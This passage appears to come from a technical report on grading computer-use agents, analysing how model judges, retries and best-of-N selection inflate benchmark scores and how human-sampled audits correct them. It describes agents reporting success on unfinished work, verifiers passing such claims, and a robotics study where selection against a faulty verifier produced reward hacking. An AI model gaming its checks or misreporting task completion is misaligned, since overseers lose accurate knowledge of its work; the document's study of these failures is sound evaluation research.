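### What a newer model changed

In the rows with GPT-5.2, Rosset and colleagues replaced the old judges' models but kept their prompts and screenshot selection. With the new model, the judges passed far fewer failed runs but rejected more successful ones. On the 140 runs, the upgraded WebJudge rejected more than half of the true successes.

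The Universal Verifier's advantage seems to come from both its design and the model running it, although Rosset and colleagues credit only the design. In one of their tests, GPT-4o passed 36% of the failures in the 140 runs when it ran the whole Universal Verifier, compared with 45% when it ran the WebVoyager judge. The design also halved GPT-4o's false negative rate, from 0.24 to 0.12, but the false positive rate came close to zero only with newer models.

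Newer models also do well on narrower questions. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divided desktop tasks into about nine subgoals each and had GPT-5.6-Sol judge whether the agent had completed them. The judge matched the human labels on 94.1% of subgoals, while a second person matched them on 95.6%. Judging whole tasks is harder, since one misjudged subgoal can change the verdict.

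A strong model can't make up for missing input. Shi and colleagues found that their judge gave a perfect financial memo only half marks because the software had dropped the memo's charts. The judge still gave credit for the chart items, though it flagged that it couldn't verify them. Once a vision model processed the charts, the score rose to 0.98.

### Regrading published benchmarks

Rosset and colleagues also regraded runs by Fara-7B and by an agent based on GPT-5:

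| Benchmark and agent | Original judge | Universal Verifier | Difference in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5 | 90.6% | 71.0% | 19.6 |
| WebVoyager, Fara-7B | 74.6% | 37.9% | 36.7 |
| Online-Mind2Web, GPT-5 | 62.0% | 48.6% | 13.4 |
| Online-Mind2Web, Fara-7B | 32.2% | 15.8% | 16.4 |
| WebTailBench, GPT-5 | 62.5% | 39.9% | 22.6 |
| WebTailBench, Fara-7B | 39.6% | 23.2% | 16.4 |

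The differences come partly from inflation and partly from the Universal Verifier rejecting good runs. If the error rates in the first table apply to Fara-7B's WebVoyager runs, a true success rate of 49% to 55% would produce the verifier's score of 37.9%. The original score would then be about 20 to 26 points too high, rather than 37.

The same correction fails for GPT-5. With a miss rate of 0.31, an agent that completed every task would score 69%, but GPT-5 scored 71.0%. The verifier must therefore miss a smaller share of successes on GPT-5's runs than on the labeled runs by Fara-7B. GPT-5's true success rate is probably between 71.0% and 90.6%, and narrowing that range would require human labels on its own runs.

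Rosset and colleagues didn't test retries or best-of-N selection, so the table doesn't show how much either adds to a score. But the original judge passed 72% of the GPT-5 runs on WebVoyager that the Universal Verifier marked as failures, which suggests that a poor judge could select many failed runs. A retry loop using the original judge would accept most of these failures instead of trying again.

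A verifier can have a low false positive rate and still not be independent of the agent it grades. Browserbase offers the Universal Verifier for both grading and training rewards, so a developer could easily train an agent with it and then use it to grade the same agent.

### Verifiers that inspect the application

A model verifier with access to the machine can use better evidence than a recording. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes one that starts after the agent has stopped. It explores the application to find where the data is, writes a list of requirements, and checks them with screenshots, file reads and database queries. It can use the agent's claim of success to decide where to look, but not as proof. If the evidence is inconclusive, the verifier abstains.

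In one test, an agent told to record one video recorded three. A judge working from the final screenshot passed the run, as did a script that a model had written for the task. VeriCUA found the extra clips in the phone's media store.

| Benchmark | Screenshot judge, false positive rate | Generated script, false positive rate | VeriCUA, false positive rate | Runs VeriCUA decided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
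| AndroidWorld | 15.4% | 16.9% | 7.7% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 27.9% | 25.9% | 13.9% | 78% |
| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | 24.8% | 21.7% | 5.4% | 70% |

These rates count an abstention as a failure, which helps keep VeriCUA's false positives low, but VeriCUA passed only 60% of the true successes on ScienceBoard. An evaluator could have people grade the undecided runs instead of counting them as failures.

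The reference labels came from the benchmarks' official scripts, which sometimes mislabel runs. Sun and colleagues report that about 18 of VeriCUA's 28 false positives on OSWorld were good runs that the script had wrongly failed. Relabeling them would reduce VeriCUA's false positive rate from 13.9% to about 5.5%. It would probably reduce the other judges' rates too, so the size of VeriCUA's lead is uncertain.

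Much of the benefit seems to depend on access to the machine. With only recordings, VeriCUA was right on 70.4% of a set of hard runs, and a single call to Claude Opus 4.8 was right on 69.7%. On the full set, the single call did better, with 89.7% against VeriCUA's 87.2%. VeriCUA ran on the smaller Gemini 3 Flash, which may partly explain these results. But on live websites, a more elaborate verifier can't replace human review of a sample of runs.

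### Human reviewers make mistakes too

People judge runs differently from models, but the same things can mislead both. One Browserbase annotator admitted giving too much credit to "workflows that looked mostly correct". On one task, the agent had to find the cheapest used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. It set the right filters and sorted by price, then chose a car that wasn't the cheapest on the screen. The annotator trusted the procedure and noticed the mistake only after reading the Universal Verifier's explanation.

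After seeing the verifier's verdicts, the annotators changed 34 outcome judgments, about one in six. In 31 cases they changed a success to a failure, in agreement with the verifier. Some of these changes were clearly corrections, but in others the annotators may have deferred to the verifier, and the final labels don't show which. Reviewers should therefore record a blind verdict first. If they later read a judge's explanation, the evaluator should keep both their original label and their label after reading it.

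Two Browserbase annotators agreed on the outcome of 79.6% of runs before seeing the verdicts. The experts in *AgentRewardBench* agreed on 89.3% of the runs that two of them reviewed. Disagreement of this size can affect an estimate of how often verdicts are wrong. In the study by Dong and colleagues, two groups reviewed the same 104 failed runs without knowing each other's labels. One group judged 13.5% of the original verdicts to be wrong, and the other 20.2%.

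More careful labeling is possible but slow. For *OSWorld-Pro*, two people labeling runs separately reached a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance, with a maximum of 1) of 0.94 on whether a step completed a subgoal. But annotators spent 5 to 20 hours on each task, and the 305 tasks took more than 5,000 hours in total. Most evaluators can't put that much work into every run, so they need a sample.

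### Auditing a score with a sample

The audit estimates the true success rate of the runs that the agent submitted:

1. Freeze the submitted runs. Save the screenshots, actions, final answers and, if possible, a snapshot of the machine. Nobody should repeat or drop a task after learning its grade.
2. Hide the verdicts of both judges and the number of attempts. In a retry loop with feedback, the selecting judge's criticism may also appear in the agent's notes, so remove it there too.
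3. Separate the runs that the grader passed from those it failed, and draw a random sample from each group. Mix the samples before review.
4. Have two people judge each run independently, with a third to settle disagreements. Allow "can't tell" as an answer and report how often they use it.
5. Calculate the share of true successes in each group, then weight the two shares by the size of the groups.

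A review that covers only passes or only failures can move the score in only one direction. The human reviews for Browser Use and for the desktop agent Agent S3 were both of this kind.

*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) follows a similar procedure to check three judges of agent behavior. For each judge, a reviewer received four runs the judge had flagged, three it hadn't and three borderline ones, but not the judge's verdicts or the name of the agent's model. The paper then weights the results by the size of each group. One judge agreed with the reviewer on all ten runs, but in a simple random sample of that size, perfect agreement would still be compatible with a true agreement rate of about 72%.

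For an invented example, suppose that an agent with a retry loop submits one run for each of 600 tasks. The grading judge passes 582 of them (97%) and fails 18. Reviewers check a random 100 of the passes and find that 10 are really failures. They also check all 18 failed runs and agree with the judge on every one. The estimate is

0.97 × 0.90 + 0.03 × 0 = 87.3%

so the score inflation is about 10 points. The 95% confidence interval for the share of false passes runs from 5.5% to 17.4%, which puts true success between about 80% and 92%. Halving the margin to about 3 points would take roughly 380 reviews for a very large benchmark, or about 230 here, because there are only 582 passes to sample from.

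The failed runs have little effect on the estimate in this example because they could add at most 3 points. They matter more when the score is lower. If a grader failed 40% of the runs and wrongly rejected 10.7% of those, as the scripts did in the sample from Dong and colleagues, leaving the failed runs out of the sample would make the estimate about 4 points too low.

The interval accounts for sampling error but not for reviewers' mistakes. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains that errors in human labels carry over into any error rate calculated from them. Suppose the reviewers catch 90% of the false passes but also reject 5% of the good runs. If they found 10 failures in 100 passes, only about 6 would be real, and the true success rate would be about 91% instead of 87%.

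### Why ordinary error rates can't correct a selected score

It would be cheaper to take the grader's published error rates and correct the score with a formula. The usual one, from Rogan and Gladen in 1978, appears in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026). In the notation used earlier, with g1 as the grader's true positive rate and g0 as its false positive rate, it is

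true success = (reported success − g0) / (g1 − g0)

This works if the grader has the same error rates on the submitted runs as on the runs used to measure them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) first assumes that both sets come from the same distribution, and treats other cases separately. Selecting runs by the agent's own check breaks that assumption, because a grader whose errors correlate with the agent's is more likely to pass a submitted failure than an ordinary one.

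The earlier retry example shows how large the error can be. Its grader passed 90% of successes and 30% of failures on unselected runs. After ten attempts, the true success rate was 75%.

| Grader | Reported success | "Corrected" with ordinary rates | True success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent errors | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Error correlation of 0.4 | 85% | 92% | 75% |
| Identical to the selecting judge | 100% | 117% | 75% |

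With correlated errors, the correction moves the score further from the truth. It assumes that the grader wrongly rejects one success in ten, so it raises the 85% score. On the submitted runs, the grader actually passes 94% of successes and 58% of failures. With those rates, the formula gives (0.85 − 0.58) / (0.94 − 0.58), or 75%, which is the true success rate. But measuring those rates requires human labels on submitted runs, and a random sample of such labels gives the true success rate without the formula.

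*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when g1 and g0 are close together. Selection brings them closer. A grader identical to the agent's own check passes every submitted run, whether it succeeded or failed, so the denominator is zero and no correction is possible.

*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a similar case outside computer use. A model judge found no defects in a batch of conversations with agents that handle transactions, while human reviewers confirmed 23. Because the judge had reported none, the formula couldn't recover any of them.

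## What retries and selection gained when people or scripts graded them

In several studies, a model decided which runs to keep or repeat, but people or scripts graded the results, so a higher score is good evidence that real success increased. Scores rose by anywhere from less than one to 18 percentage points, and much of that difference comes from the judge model.

### Why retries helped Agent-E less than the formula predicts

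In *Multimodal Auto Validation For Self-Refinement in Web Agents*, Azam, Abuelsaad and colleagues (2024) added a validator to Agent-E, a web agent from the company Emergence. The models are obsolete, but the study is useful because a person decided whether each task was complete.

Agent-E has a planner that sets high-level steps, such as searching for white shoes, and a browser agent that carries them out. When the planner finishes, a validator judges the work. If it finds the task incomplete, it explains why, and the planner revises its plan and tries again. The validator received the planner's log, the screenshots, or the screenshots with the final answer. The retry experiment used every second WebVoyager task, 322 in all.

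Azam and colleagues had first compared each validator with human labels on runs without retries. The validator that read the planner's log correctly passed 66.56% of the runs, correctly rejected 17.68%, wrongly passed 7.40% and wrongly rejected 8.36%. Failures made up 25.08% of the runs, so its false positive rate was 29.5% (7.40/25.08), although its overall accuracy was 84%.

| Validator's evidence | False positive rate | Good runs rejected | Success after retries, graded by people |
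| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planner's log | 30% | 11% | 79.8% |
| Screenshots | 17% | 33% | 81.2% |
| Screenshots and final answer | 20% | 16% | 79.4% |
| No validator | – | – | 76.2% |

The three gains are 3 to 5 points each. With 322 tasks, the difference between two separate sets of runs has a standard error of about 3 points, so any one of these gains could be luck. All three also share a baseline, so they aren't independent confirmations.

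The simple retry model predicts a larger gain. With one retry, and a system that submits the second answer whatever the validator thinks of it, success should be the 66.56% that the validator correctly passes, plus a 74.92% chance of success on the 26.04% that it rejects:

0.6656 + 0.2604 × 0.7492 = 86.1%

More retries would bring the prediction closer to 90%. The human graders found 79.8%.

The most likely reason is that the tasks vary in difficulty. At the measured error rates, the validator would correctly reject failed work on about 17% of the tasks. A gain of 3.6 points means that retries fixed only about a fifth of these, assuming they didn't turn any successes into failures. The formula assumes that a retry succeeds three times out of four, but the agent had already failed these tasks once and probably couldn't do some of them. On Booking.com, which the paper describes as one of the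 hardest sites, the success rate was still only 24% after retries.

The two experiments also used different validators. The error rates come from GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4V, while GPT-4o judged the work in the retry loop. If GPT-4o passed more failures or gave worse advice than those models, the formula had the wrong inputs.

The best result, 81.24%, came from the screenshot validator, but Azam and colleagues left out tasks where no screenshot could be captured during the run. The log validator's 79.81% matches 257 successes in 322 tasks, while no whole number of successes out of 322 gives 81.24%. On Booking.com, the percentages fit 7 successes in 17 tasks with screenshots and 5 in 21 with the log, so the screenshot results seem to omit several tasks on a site where the agent usually failed. The screenshot validator's lead over the log validator may come entirely from these omissions.

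In the study, an agent and its validator also made the same mistake. On sites with complicated controls, the browser agent sometimes failed to set a filter, but the planner treated the filter as set. The validator that read the planner's log tended to accept this error. If that validator had also graded the final answers, the simple retry model predicts a reported score of about 93%, compared with true success of 86%.

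### Scoring runs one by one or comparing them

Agent S3, a desktop agent from Simular Research, uses best-of-N selection instead of retries. *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways of choosing among ten runs of each of 361 OSWorld tasks. The benchmark's scripts graded the chosen run.

The first method used WebJudge, adapted to desktop tasks, to score each run separately from 1 to 5. The system submitted the run with the highest score, breaking ties at random. With GPT-5 Mini as the agent, a single run succeeded on 49.8% of the tasks and the run chosen from ten succeeded on 50.4%, a difference of about two tasks.

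The second method, Behavior Judge, first turns each run into a narrative. For every step, a model receives the action and the screenshots from before and after it, and writes down what changed. Software marks where the pointer clicked and adds a close-up of that spot, because agents often treat a missed click as successful. The judge then receives all ten narratives, with the first and last screenshot of each run, and picks the best run. This raised GPT-5 Mini's success rate to 60.2%. With GPT-5 as the agent, it raised the success rate from 62.6% to 69.9%.

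A further test with the ten GPT-5 Mini runs helps to separate the effect of comparing runs from the effect of the narratives:

| How the judge chooses | Success |
| --- | --- |
| No choice (single run) | 49.8% |
| Separate scores from WebJudge | 50.4% |
| Comparison of short summaries | 55.0% |
| Comparison of five screenshots per run | 56.0% |
| Comparison of captions for each screenshot | 56.8% |
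| Comparison of narratives | 60.2% |

Comparing the runs gained about 6 points, even with only five screenshots from each. The narratives added another 4 points. Captions were less useful, probably because they describe each screen separately and leave the judge to work out what each action did.

Scoring each run separately works poorly partly because the scores are too similar. Ten runs must share five possible scores, and judges tend to use the top of the scale. When Andrade and colleagues asked a model for a confidence score on each web run, 74% of the scores fell in the top tenth of the range. If several runs tie for first place, the system has to choose among them at random. Finer scales don't necessarily solve this. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) examined scores from GPT-5.6-luna on 36 command-line tasks that each had both successful and failed runs. The median gap between the scores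 of successful and failed runs was 0.049, and on 14 tasks it was below 0.02.

Comparing two runs is easier for the judge than scoring each one separately. It only has to decide which run changed the right column, not how good a spreadsheet is in general. It also can't give every run the same high mark. This agrees with Landesberg's result for chat responses, where direct comparison captured far more of the possible gain than separate scores did.

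The test doesn't prove that WebJudge is a poor selector. GPT-5 compared the narratives, but Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues don't name the model that produced the WebJudge scores, so a difference in models could explain part of the gap. The comparison prompt also contains advice that closely fits OSWorld. Under it, the judge should prefer runs that close Chrome's settings tab and avoid adding unnecessary spreadsheet columns, or, if no run succeeds, one that declares the task impossible. Such rules help a judge predict what the scripts will accept, which isn't always what a user wants.

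Smaller gains on other benchmarks suggest that the method isn't just fitted to OSWorld. Choosing among three GPT-5 runs raised success from 50.2% to 56.6% on WindowsAgentArena, a set of 154 Windows tasks, and from 68.1% to 71.6% on AndroidWorld, a gain of four tasks.

### How much of the possible gain selection captured

On 159 of the OSWorld tasks, some of the ten GPT-5 runs passed the script and others failed. The judge could affect the score only on these tasks. It picked a passing run on 78.4% of them, while a random pick would have passed on about 62%, calculated from the overall scores. The difference is about 26 tasks. Chance would typically move the result by six or fewer, so this gain is very unlikely to be luck.

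The same figures imply a pass@10 of about 79%, which is what perfect selection would have scored. Selection raised the agent's score from 62.6% to 69.9%, a little over two fifths of the possible gain.

Adding more kinds of agent raises this ceiling, but doesn't always improve the choice. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also tested sets of four runs from different models:

| Agents supplying the four runs | Success of the chosen run | Pass@4 |
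| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 Mini | 57.0% | 68.2% |
| GPT-5 | 66.5% | 74.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.9% | 74.5% |
| GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.6% | 79.1% |
| These three and Gemini 3 | 68.4% | 80.5% |

The most varied set had the highest pass@4, but the runs chosen from it did worse than those chosen from Claude Opus 4.5's runs alone. A developer who reported only pass@4 would have ranked the two sets in the wrong order.

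The best result, 72.6%, came from ten runs split between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The paper describes this as surpassing human performance, but the lead over the human baseline of 72.36% is less than one task out of 361. The system also made ten attempts at each task.

### Rechecking only the runs that scripts rejected

The judge's choice failed the grading script on 35 of the 159 tasks. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues reviewed these by hand and concluded that the judge was wrong on only 12, and that the scripts had rejected the other 23 because they accept only one predefined solution. Correcting for this raised the judge's selection accuracy from 78.4% to 92.8% and the success rate on all tasks from 69.9% to 76.3%.

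Some of the corrections are surely right, given how strict OSWorld's scripts are. But the review was one-sided because it left out about 124 choices that the scripts had passed.

That omission may matter less than it seems. In *Agentic Reward Modeling*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) audited every OSWorld-Verified run by Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the scripts had passed, about 200, and found no wrong passes. Two people then reviewed the runs that the scripts had failed. One judged 37 of them successful and the other 35, and they agreed on 34. In one of these, the agent was asked to rename a photo of Mount Hua after the mountain and called it "Mount Huashan.jpg", a name the script didn't accept.

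The larger problem is that the Agent S3 review changed the grades of the chosen runs but not the baseline runs. If the scripts are too strict, they also reject good runs that the judge didn't choose. The corrections from Cui and colleagues would raise Claude Sonnet 4.5's single-run success rate from 55.9% to about 65% without any selection. Agent S3's reviewed score of 76.3% therefore can't be compared with its unreviewed single-run score of 62.6%.

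The review could make the gain from selection either larger or smaller, depending on how often the scripts were wrong about the other runs. These are two possibilities for the 159 tasks:

| Assumption about the runs the judge didn't choose | Random pick | Judge's pick | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Script grades are correct, as in the original comparison | 62% | 78% | 17 points |
| Scripts reject the same share of good runs as among the chosen ones (16%) | 73% | 93% | 19 points |
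| The same share of rejected runs is good as among the chosen ones (66%) | 87% | 93% | 6 points |

In the last case, most of the 92.8% would come from tasks where almost any choice was good. The audit by Cui and colleagues supports the middle row, because the scripts in that audit had rejected about 14% of the good runs. But it covers a different agent and the whole benchmark. Reviewing a random sample of unchosen runs from the same 159 tasks would show directly which case holds.

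The reviewers could also have been lenient because they knew which runs the judge had picked. Sun and colleagues avoided that problem in their audit of VeriCUA by giving flagged runs to a model from another family and withholding the verifier's verdict and the original label.

Eight of the 12 confirmed mistakes came from errors in the narratives that the judge read. In one, an agent asked to make a photo's colors more vibrant set vibrancy to −17, but the model writing the narrative missed the minus sign and reported that the agent had raised it to 17. In the other four, the agent made a change with code, failed to notice it, and then overwrote it by working through the screen. The judge chose these runs because their narratives described more activity than those of runs that had finished the job in one step.

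### A stricter verifier made from the same model

Andrade and colleagues improved the judge without changing its model. Their method, self-grounded verification, reduces agreement bias by splitting the judging into two steps. The model first receives only the task and the opening screenshot, and describes how people usually complete such a task. It then receives the full run and judges it using that description.

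When the model wrote its description and its verdict in a single prompt, the share of failures it caught rose only from 47% to 49%, apparently because it adapted the description to what the agent had done. Writing them in separate steps raised the share to 71%, but the share of good runs it passed fell from 90% to 84%.

These figures come from VisualWebArena, a set of 910 tasks, many of which include images, on self-hosted websites. Andrade and colleagues first repaired the benchmark's grading scripts. On a separate set of runs labeled by people, the repair raised the share of successful runs that the scripts passed from 58% to 92%, and the repaired scripts passed none of the failed ones. The grader for the results below is therefore better than most.

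In one experiment, the verifier checked the agent's answer before submission on VisualWebArena and its progress every five steps on OSWorld. If the verifier found a problem, the agent received its criticism and continued.

| | VisualWebArena | OSWorld |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent alone | 45% | 22% |
| With an ordinary verifier | 46% | 24% |
| With self-grounded verification | 54% | 27% |

Both verifiers used Gemini 2.5 Flash, which also drove the agent on VisualWebArena. An agent can therefore gain about 9 points of real success by checking its work with its own model, but ordinary verification gained only 1. An appendix gives smaller gains of 5 and 2 points for self-grounded verification, but the detailed results support the larger figures. On OSWorld, part of the gain comes from checking more often. When the verifier checked only at the end, success was 23.4% with the ordinary verifier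 and 24.9% with the self-grounded one.

Retries gave a similar result on VisualWebArena, where the agent wrote a reflection based on the verifier's verdict after each attempt and used it in the next. The success rate soon stopped improving with the ordinary verifier, but it rose by up to 10.4 points with self-grounded verification and by up to 21 points after three rounds when the scripts supplied the verdicts. The scripts also graded the final results, so the 21-point gain would include any wrong passes they made, although the repaired scripts seem to make few.

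Stricter checking did little damage. The self-grounded verifier wrongly rejected good work on 7.4% of tasks, but this caused the agent to fail only 0.8% of all tasks. One of those tasks accepted an item from either Ohio or Pennsylvania. The agent had a correct answer, but the verifier required the cheapest item from both states, and the agent ran out of steps while trying to compare them.

The method doesn't remove the model's visual errors. On one task, the agent and the verifier both miscounted the objects in an image, so the verifier accepted the wrong answer.

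### The same runs with different judges

Agent S3's developers also kept the runs fixed and changed only the models used for selection. The agent in this test was Qwen3-VL-30B, a fairly small open model, which attempted each OSWorld task ten times.

| Model that writes the narratives | Model that compares them | Success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (average single run) | None | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | Qwen3-VL-30B | 40.9% |
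| GPT-5 | Qwen3-VL-30B | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | GPT-5 | 49.4% |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 51.5% |

Success rose by 7.6 points even when the small model judged its own runs. When GPT-5 both wrote the narratives and did the comparison, the gain on the same runs was 18.2 points. Using GPT-5 only for the comparison raised success more than using it only for the narratives.

This is the best evidence that self-checking can produce real gains and that their size depends on the judge. Using the agent's own model to select its runs is often worthwhile, so a blanket rule against using one model for everything is too simple.

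A larger judge isn't always better. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) gave several judges the same pools of runs from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, and SWE-bench Verified. Scout, a verifier with only 4 billion parameters that had learned from detailed records of agent failures, outperformed two much larger general models:

| Judge | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified |
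| --- | --- | --- |
| Scout | 90.2% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.3% | 75.8% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 80.9% | 77.4% |

The two Gemini models swapped ranks between the benchmarks, so a judge's results on one set of tasks may not predict its results on another. Scout's lead was also much larger on command-line tasks, which supplied most of its training examples.

Access to the machine can reduce the number of runs a judge needs. Cui and colleagues built a verifier that examines the recording, then runs commands or opens applications to inspect the result if it needs more evidence. In best-of-N selection on OSWorld-Verified, it did as well with five runs as the other judges did with eight. Scripts graded this test because human review of so many runs would have cost too much.

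A good judge can't raise success if the system can't act on its verdict. In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026), a verifier could block an agent's completed work on simulated retail-service tasks. It cut the share of episodes that passed with a wrong result from 58% to 21%. True success hardly differed, at 40.2% with the verifier and 37.9% without it. Fewer false reports of success may be valuable to a shop, but a benchmark that counts only completed tasks wouldn't show that improvement.

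### Retried runs with two sets of grades

No published study seems to have graded the same retried computer-use runs with both the selecting judge and an independent grader. That comparison would measure score inflation directly. The studies above show how much real success rose, but not how large a rise the selecting judge would have reported.

Andrade and colleagues come closest, comparing the verifier's verdicts on VisualWebArena with the script results before and after its feedback. The ordinary verifier approved failed work on 30% of the tasks, so the agent got no useful criticism and the failures stood. If the same verifier had graded the benchmark and repeated its verdicts, it would have counted all of these as successes, making the score 30 points too high, minus the percentage of tasks where it rejected good runs. With self-grounded verification, the verifier's error rate on ordinary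 runs still implies wrong approvals on about 16% of the tasks.

Without retries, the retail study's verifier accepted 130 of 229 episodes (57%), while the independent check found 92 (40%) correct. Using the verifier's acceptances as the grade would have inflated the score by about 17 points. *TeamBench* (2026), which tests teams of agents with separate roles, has verdicts from both verifiers and a deterministic grader for 1,083 runs. The verifiers accepted 49.4% of the work that failed the grader and rejected only 6.6% of the work that passed. These verdicts show how lenient a verifier can be, but not how its errors accumulate when a system retries until the verifier accepts its work.

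*Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) tests agents that use software tools, and its design is nearly the right one. The agents write their own evaluators and make a second attempt, and the benchmarks' correct answers are used only for scoring afterwards. The paper finds that most of the remaining improvement could come from choosing better between attempts rather than from producing better ones.

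In robotics, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) measured selected actions with both a faulty verifier's predicted reward and the clean reward. On a task of placing a frying pan, increasing the number of candidates from 5 to 75 raised the predicted reward from 0.119 to 0.196, while the clean reward fell from 0.0036 to −0.0014. The robot almost never completed this task with either number of candidates. On a soda handover task, completion fell from 50% to 10%. Both tasks were chosen because they show the effect strongly, so they don't indicate how common it is. With a perfect verifier, a similar increase in candidates raised safe completion across all 60 test cases from 43.8% to 49.8%.

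## Designing the comparison and reporting the result

To separate real gains from inflation, an evaluator needs two sets of grades for the same runs, one from an independent grader and one from the selecting judge. The independent grader supplies four success rates:

- **One attempt:** the ordinary agent, without retries or selection.
- **Random pick:** the average success rate of the N runs the judge chooses from.
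- **Selected run:** the run the judge chose.
- **Best possible pick:** the share of tasks on which at least one of the N runs succeeded, which is pass@N.

The first two should be nearly equal if the N runs are plain repeats of the ordinary agent. They can differ if the developer made the runs more varied, for example by mixing models. Without the random pick, readers would credit the judge with the effect of that change.

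Landesberg measures selection by the share of the possible gain it recovers:

(selected − random) / (best − random)

This is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for one that performs at chance, and negative for one that does worse.

Suppose an agent makes five runs of each of 300 tasks. All five succeed on 120 tasks and all five fail on 60. Across the other 120 tasks, half the runs succeed, and the judge picks a successful run for 87 of them.

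| | Independent grader | Selecting judge's own grades |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One attempt | 61% | 73% |
| Random pick | 60% | 72% |
| Selected run | 69% | 88% |
| Best possible pick | 80% | 88% |

Selection gained 9 of a possible 20 points, or 45%. By the judge's own grades, the gain is 16 points, and the final score is 19 points too high. The judge also appears to recover 100% of the possible gain, because whenever it passes at least one run, it picks one of those. The share of the possible gain recovered is therefore only meaningful when calculated from an independent grader's scores.

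The two differences should appear beside the ratio. If the best possible pick beats the random pick by only 3 percentage points on 300 tasks, the gap is nine tasks, and three lucky choices would change the recovered share by 33 percentage points.

If people do the grading, they can review a random sample of tasks but must label all N runs of each sampled task. A retry loop stops at the first accepted run, so the later runs are missing. If the loop gives the agent no feedback, the evaluator can run the remaining attempts and grade them. If it does give feedback, later attempts depend on earlier verdicts, so the result of a randomly picked attempt means little. In that case, the evaluator can report the success of the first attempt, the submitted run and the best attempt made.

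### Agreement with people doesn't show that a judge can select

GPT-5 recovered only 21% of the possible gain in Landesberg's best-of-4 study, although its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels. Selection depends on differences between responses to the same prompt, and these made up only 19% of the variation in the labels. In computer use, a judge might give higher scores to simple lookups, which agents usually complete, than to long bookings, which they often fail, but this wouldn't help it find the one good booking among five.

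How well a judge appears to perform also depends on the mix of examples. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad response to each set, the same judge's correlation rose to 0.82 and its recovered gain to 67%. A validation set full of obviously abandoned runs would likewise make a judge look better at selection than it is. In a test where one model wrote all four responses, as in ordinary best-of-N selection, the correlation was 0.70 and the recovered gain was 2%, though the 2% is very rough because the test had only 24 prompts.

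Some judges do much better. On a shared sample of 500 prompts, GPT-5.2 recovered 69% of the gain, Claude Sonnet 4 recovered 48% and Llama-3.3-70B recovered 19%. The format of the judgment also matters, but no one format was always better. Direct comparison beat separate scores in the tests described earlier, but when GPT-4.1-mini compared every pair among four responses, it recovered 12%, against 26% with separate scores.

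*Branch-and-Commit for Frozen RL Agents* (2026) models a judge that finds the best run with probability α and otherwise picks at random from the whole set. The judge's recovered gain is then α. Landesberg's judge picked the best of four responses 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% by chance, which corresponds to an α of about 9%. Its measured recovered gain was higher, at 21%, because its wrong picks still tended to be better than average. This advantage may disappear with pass-or-fail grading, where a near miss gets no credit.

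In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested judges on the work of research agents, which search for sources and write reports. They inserted a single flaw into a copy of each agent's record or report, such as an invented citation or a dropped search condition. A judge was right if it scored the original higher than the flawed copy. The best of 14 judges was right on 46% of reasoning flaws, 55% of tool-use flaws and 48% of report flaws. Ties counted as wrong, which is one reason a judge could be right less than half the time.

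Accuracy fell further when the original had to outscore four to seven flawed versions at once, especially when the judges were scoring the agent's process. Part of this drop is expected because a random choice is right half the time with two candidates, but only one time in five to eight with the larger sets. The same applies to a best-of-N system when only one of its runs succeeded, so accuracy on pairs overstates how often the judge would pick that run.

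A less accurate judge can be more useful for training. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used judges to train models to answer medical and scientific questions. Switching GPT-OSS-20B from true-or-false verdicts to ratings from 0 to 10 lowered its accuracy, but the models trained on its ratings did better in seven of eight comparisons. The ratings produced fewer ties, so they provided more information for training. But the final grader was GPT-OSS-120B, and training with a judge from the same family may have partly taught the models to give answers that this grader rates highly.

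The surest test is to let the judge choose among runs and then check its choices. *SkillTV-Bench* (2026) does this with stored agent runs and labels hidden from the judges. A single run succeeded 22.9% of the time. With ten runs to choose from, the best selector reached 45.5%, while GPT-5.2, the best of Landesberg's five judges on chat responses, ended slightly below the single-run rate. The test covered only 14 tasks, so I wouldn't put much weight on the exact figures.

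Developers should also report results for more than one value of N, because publishing only the best result would bring back the winner's curse. Two of the other selectors in *SkillTV-Bench* did best with five runs and worse with more. On OSWorld, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues found that selection with WebJudge improved slightly up to about four runs, levelled off, and dropped at around ten.

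### Separating variation between runs from judge error

Browser Use ran an agent based on GPT-5.5 five times on the same 106 tasks. The agent passed 64 tasks in every run, 40 in only some runs and 2 in none. Each run scored about 85%, but the agent passed 104 tasks at least once. Zunic attributes the variation to the agent and the web, with causes such as misread filters, wrong clicks and blocked sites.

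We can't establish that from the pass counts alone, because a model judge decided which runs passed. Suppose the agent succeeded in all five runs of each of 104 tasks, but the judge randomly rejected one run in ten. About 59% of the tasks (0.9⁵), or 61, would pass all five times and the other 43 would vary, which is close to the real split. I doubt that judge error explains most of the variation, but we need other evidence to rule it out.

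Grading some runs twice helps show how much of the variation in verdicts comes from the judge. If two runs of the same task get different verdicts 20% of the time, and two gradings of the same run differ 6% of the time, the other 14 percentage points come from differences between the runs. Subtracting the 6% removes the judge's random errors but not its consistent ones, so the evaluator still needs human labels or scripted checks.

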